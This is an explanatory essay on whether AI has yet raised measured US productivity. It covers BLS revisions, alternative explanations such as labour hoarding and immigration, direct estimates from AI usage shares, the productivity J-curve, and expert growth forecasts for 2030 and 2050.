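Whatever AI adds to research or to ordinary work should eventually appear in national statistics on output per hour. Recent U.S. figures look strong. Output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, with output growing 3.7 percent and hours worked only 0.1 percent, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data reported by The Tribune (2026).

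Productivity grew 2.1 percent from the same quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). This is a better guide than the annual rate, which is how much productivity would grow if one quarter's pace continued for a year. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in 2007–19. Output per hour is now about 4.7 percent higher than it would have been at the 2007–19 pace.

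None of this shows an effect of AI. Growth of 2.2 percent a year is the same as the average since 1947, so the slow years before the pandemic were the unusual ones. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after three of the almost seven years since 2019 had passed. Output per hour also rises for many reasons besides new technology.

### How far the figures move

The quarterly figures also change a lot after the Bureau first publishes them. Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions* (2026) reports the revision for late 2025, and Quartz (2026) the one for early 2026.

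| Quarter | First estimate, percent a year | Later estimate, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6 | Still preliminary in early December |

The 3.6 percent could be revised up or down, and a typical revision is larger than the entire yearly gain in most of the forecasts. In December the Bureau cut its estimate of September job growth from 60,000 to 3,000, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). Fewer jobs mean fewer hours, which raises output per hour, but removing 57,000 jobs from one month of the quarter would add only about 0.05 points to the annual rate. Revisions to output usually have a larger effect.

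### Other reasons for faster growth

If a restaurant's ten staff serve 100 meals on a quiet evening and 120 on a busy one, output per hour is 20 percent higher on the busy evening, even though the restaurant has no better methods or equipment. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity (TFP) that removes this effect by estimating how hard people and machines are working. This measure grew by 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by an economist at the Washington think tank CSIS.

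CSIS exaggerates the effect of adjusting for how hard people and machines are working when it concludes that almost no productivity growth remains after the adjustment. TFP normally grows more slowly than output per hour, and in 2005–18 it grew by only 0.4 percent a year. Growth of 0.07 percent is still weak, but one year of a noisy series isn't enough to show whether technology has stopped improving.

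CSIS thinks firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did, and have since let their workforces shrink. Output kept growing at its earlier pace while annual growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year.

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from comparing industries. Those that had held on to the most workers through 2021 cut hours the most after 2022. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI, including one based on conversations with Claude, predicted which industries cut hours or where productivity sped up. But the industry productivity data end in 2024, when people used AI in only about 4 percent of work hours. The comparison is therefore good evidence that AI didn't start the pickup, but weak evidence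 about 2025 and 2026. If CSIS is right, growth should slow once firms have no surplus workers left.

Average productivity can also rise when less productive workers leave the workforce. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) points out that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. The US labour force shrank by about a million people, or 0.6 percent, in the year to November 2026. If those people had produced half as much per hour as the average worker, their leaving would have raised average productivity by about 0.3 percent. Some were probably retiring professionals who produced more than average, so the real effect may be smaller.

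In a November 2026 review of the evidence, Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board found that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent pickup in growth mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. Still, they expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually, and think growth may rise further over the next several years as firms learn to use it better. These are their own views, not the Federal Reserve's.

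### The case that AI is already visible

The economist Alex Imas reads the same statistics differently. In his running review of the evidence, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026), he first wrote that the gains in experiments had not yet appeared in the national data. He changed his mind in March 2026 because of a large upward revision.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left its estimates of output unchanged, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had doubted that AI was affecting the national figures, came to think that it might be. He calculated that output per hour at the end of 2025 was 2.2 percent above what the Congressional Budget Office had forecast just before the pandemic.

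Erik Brynjolfsson had made the argument a few weeks earlier in the Financial Times. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He noted that employers had added far fewer jobs than first reported, while GDP grew at a 3.7 percent rate in the fourth quarter.

Later data weakened that argument. Five days after his article, the official estimate put GDP growth for that quarter at 1.4 percent, held down partly by a government shutdown. The next revision then lowered the estimate of productivity growth for the quarter from 2.8 to 1.8 percent. With that change, productivity grew 2.5 percent over the four quarters of 2025, or 2.1 percent comparing the 2025 average with the 2024 average. Growth for 2025 was still good, but the surge at the end of the year largely disappeared.

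The revision to hours also can't show why firms needed fewer hours of work. AI would reduce hours, but so would shedding surplus workers. The gap between output growth and job growth isn't unusual either. The Economist finds that output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in almost a third of the years since 1950.

Productivity growth has not sped up since Imas wrote. It was 2.5 percent over the year to the end of 2025 and 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, even though more people were using AI at work. The comparison is rough because only the first period includes one very strong quarter.

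### Estimating AI's contribution directly

Another approach is to multiply the share of work hours in which people use AI by how much more they get done in those hours, without using the national totals.

In February 2026, The Economist estimated that AI was adding 0.25–0.5 points to productivity growth over a year. The share of work hours spent using AI had risen by 1.6 points, from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. The Economist multiplied that rise by the 15 to 30 percent gain that a review of studies had found in real workplaces, which gives 0.24 to 0.48 points before rounding.

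By spring 2026, the share of work hours spent using AI had reached 6.3 percent. The same calculation then gives a productivity gain of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year since late 2024, and a total gain of 0.9 to 1.9 percent from all AI use so far. For every 100 hours worked, this means the 6.3 hours with AI would produce what used to take 7.2 to 8.2 hours.

Other estimates made from workers' reports are similar. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated in 2025 that generative AI had raised productivity by as much as 1.1 to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT came out, according to Imas. In September 2026, its survey showed a gain of about 5 percent, according to The New Republic, which doesn't say whether that covers all workers or only those who use AI. It probably covers only those who use AI, because 45 percent of workers do, and a 5 percent gain for each of them would be about 2.2 percent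 for all workers, which matches the share of all hours that workers in the survey say they save.

These figures are probably upper bounds. They are based on workers' own reports, count all the time saved as if it went to equally useful work, and leave out the cost of the AI. Executives' answers about revenue and employment also imply a smaller gain, 0.6 percent for 2025. Agents that work unattended add to the true gain, but probably not yet by enough to offset these factors.

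The upper bound of 0.9 to 1.9 percent for AI's effect is only a fifth to two fifths of the 4.7 percent by which productivity has exceeded its old pace. Measured against the Congressional Budget Office's forecast, the excess is Furman's 2.2 percent, and AI could account for much of it. So whether AI could explain the good figures depends partly on what growth we think was normal before, and economists disagree about that too. If workers' reports are right, AI is already adding 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, which is several times Acemoglu's 0.07 but too small to distinguish from revisions of half a point or more.

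### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that the statistics understate a new technology's effect in its early years and overstate it later. They call this the productivity J-curve, after the shape of a line that dips before it rises.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, five of them redesign the firm's procedures around AI instead of making anything for sale. In the fourth year they return to their normal work, and the new procedures raise everyone's output by 8 percent.

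| Year | Units sold | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the new procedures as a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 108 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

In the statistics, the firm's productivity falls by 5 percent and then rises by almost 14 percent, though the firm never became less productive. If it had spent the same money on a machine, the statistics would have counted the machine as output in years 2 and 3 and as capital in year 4. They don't count most spending on training and reorganisation as either. Official TFP in year 4 therefore includes the whole gain, although part of it is a return on the ten worker-years that went into the procedures.

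The effect may have been large for computers. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting such investments related to software and computer hardware would put the level of TFP 15.9 percent above the official figure, according to Imas. If that gap built up over 30 years, it would add about half a percentage point a year to TFP growth.

For the J-curve to hide AI's gains in the national data, firms would need to spend a lot on reorganisation, and more each year. A firm that always puts 5 percent of its staff time into new procedures has lower measured productivity, but its productivity grows at the same rate. Hiding an extra 0.3 percentage points of annual productivity growth would require unmeasured investment to rise by 0.3 percent of output every year.

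The median firm in the Duke and Federal Reserve survey planned to spend about $300 per employee on AI in 2026, or 0.2 percent of output for a worker who produces $150,000 a year. If reorganising work cost ten times as much as the AI, firms would be putting 2 percent of output into it, enough to hide the whole direct estimate. If reorganising cost about the same as the AI, the J-curve would hide very little. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for AI, but executives use AI for only an hour and a half a week, which suggests that their firms are not in the middle of an expensive reorganisation.

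The theory also can't be tested against national figures if slow growth counts as the dip and fast growth as the recovery. Imas uses the dip to explain why gains have been missing from the national data. Brynjolfsson used the same curve in February to argue that the dip was ending and that the good figures for 2025 were the start of the rise.

Data on individual firms and industries could test the J-curve. If it is right, those that reorganised first should fall behind others and then overtake them. CSIS found no sign of either by 2024 in the industries most exposed to AI, which suggests that the curve had not started or was too shallow to see. If firms that rebuilt their work around AI in 2025 are no more productive than similar firms by about 2030, the J-curve will be a poor explanation for the missing gains. Some delay is reasonable to expect. A Federal Reserve staff note (2026) describes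 the usual order for technologies of this kind, in which better and cheaper products come first, then adoption and investment, and only then measurable productivity gains.

### Data centres and the things GDP leaves out

The investment part of that sequence is already visible in GDP. Furman estimated that spending on data centres and related capital accounted for about 90 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to The Economist. But building a data centre doesn't make banks or hospitals more productive.

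If a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, including $600 million on imported chips, GDP rises by $400 million because statisticians subtract imports. They also count the builders' hours, so output per hour rises only if the builders produce more per hour there than they would have elsewhere. Once the centre is running, it adds to capital deepening, but TFP in the rest of the economy rises only when people use the computers to do their own work better. Imports are a large part of the actual boom too, since many of the chips come from Taiwan and South Korea, according to the research firm Gavekal in Exame's *Crescimento artificial* (2026).

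Gavekal nevertheless thinks AI is already helping, because productivity has risen in 13 of the 14 quarters since late 2022 and much of the gain is in services. It thinks GDP growth has stayed near its average of 2.3 percent because the workforce is shrinking. The 13 quarterly gains are weak evidence that AI is helping, because productivity rises in most quarters anyway.

Other effects of AI could make the official figures too low. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, possibly in part because companies have added AI features. If statisticians record the whole increase as inflation, real output will look smaller than it is. Improvements in the quality of health care are also hard to measure. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, described by Imas, radiologists had 44 percent fewer breast scans to read with AI, and screening found 29 percent more cancers. A statistic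 that counts screenings would miss the additional cancers found.

GDP excludes most free and household uses of AI. If someone uses a free chatbot to prepare a tax return instead of paying an accountant $200, GDP falls by $200, even though the return gets done and the customer keeps the money. These gains make people better off and belong in any full account of AI's value, but they don't support a forecast of faster GDP growth, because those forecasts are also about measured output.

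### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to forecast the same national statistics for 2030 and 2050. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the respondents.

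The sample has weaknesses. Only a small fraction of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted took part, and just two of the economists came from the group picked for being well known. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and location changed them little. The grant-maker that supported Erdil and Besiroglu's paper on explosive growth also funded this one.

Each person gave one forecast based on everything they believed, and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks, as reliably and at no greater cost. The table shows the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth. The last column gives the typical person's 10th and 90th percentiles for the rapid scenario in 2045–49.

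| Group | 2025–29, all considered | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, all considered | 2045–49, rapid | Range for rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0–7.0 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3–9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0–7.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5–7.1 |

The median forecasts for 2025–29 are close to 2.5 percent in every group. Most official and private forecasts are lower, at around 2 percent, but growth in 2021–25 was already 2.4 percent. If AI progress is rapid, the experts together expect growth of around 4 percent by 2050, about the same as in the United States between 1951 and 1973. They also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent, so output per worker would grow about half a point a year faster than output per adult.

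The economists' forecast for TFP is easier to compare with the models. They expect TFP to grow by 1.2 percent a year by 2030 and 1.5 percent by 2050, up from about 1.0 percent recently. If AI caused the whole increase, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030 and 0.5 by 2050. The 0.2 is above Acemoglu's 0.07 and close to the bottom of the OECD economists' range, and the 0.5 is near Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario. Rapid progress would add about 1 point by 2030, about half of the 2.10 in the extreme scenario.

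### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economists expect very capable AI but nearly ordinary growth. On average, they gave a 47 percent chance to moderate AI progress and a 14 percent chance to rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI could do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days.

Karger and colleagues calculated that most of the variation in the long-run forecasts comes from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. This contradicts Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and differ about what AI will be able to do.

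In a simplified example, two economists both expect growth of 3.5 percent if AI progress is rapid and 2.5 percent otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance and the other 50 percent, so their overall forecasts are 2.6 and 3.0 percent. A third economist agrees with the second except in expecting 7 percent growth if progress is rapid, and so forecasts about 4.8 percent. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress changes the forecast by about 0.4 points, and disagreement about its effect on growth changes it by almost 1.8.

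This split may not be clean, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two people who agree that AI will be slightly better than humans at most tasks in 2030 may still expect very different AI in 2050, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about the economy. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so people may have imagined quite different systems when they answered.

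The forecasts for 2025–29 avoid the first problem, but they still differ greatly from the models. Over the same five years, Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, in which AI does 12 percent of the economy's work in 2030, implies average GDP growth of about 3.6 percent. Their extreme scenario, in which AI does 30 percent, implies about 8 percent. The median economist expects 3.3 percent even if AI can outdo people at most tasks by 2030. An economist who expects so little growth from such capable AI must think that firms will use very little of what AI could do by then, or that using it will raise output much less than the models assume.

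In their written answers, the economists mostly gave the first reason. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, reports that they pointed to the decades that passed before electricity and personal computers raised productivity, and to the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. They also expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset some of the gains. Respondents with growth forecasts in the top fifth tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs from AI to outweigh all these obstacles.
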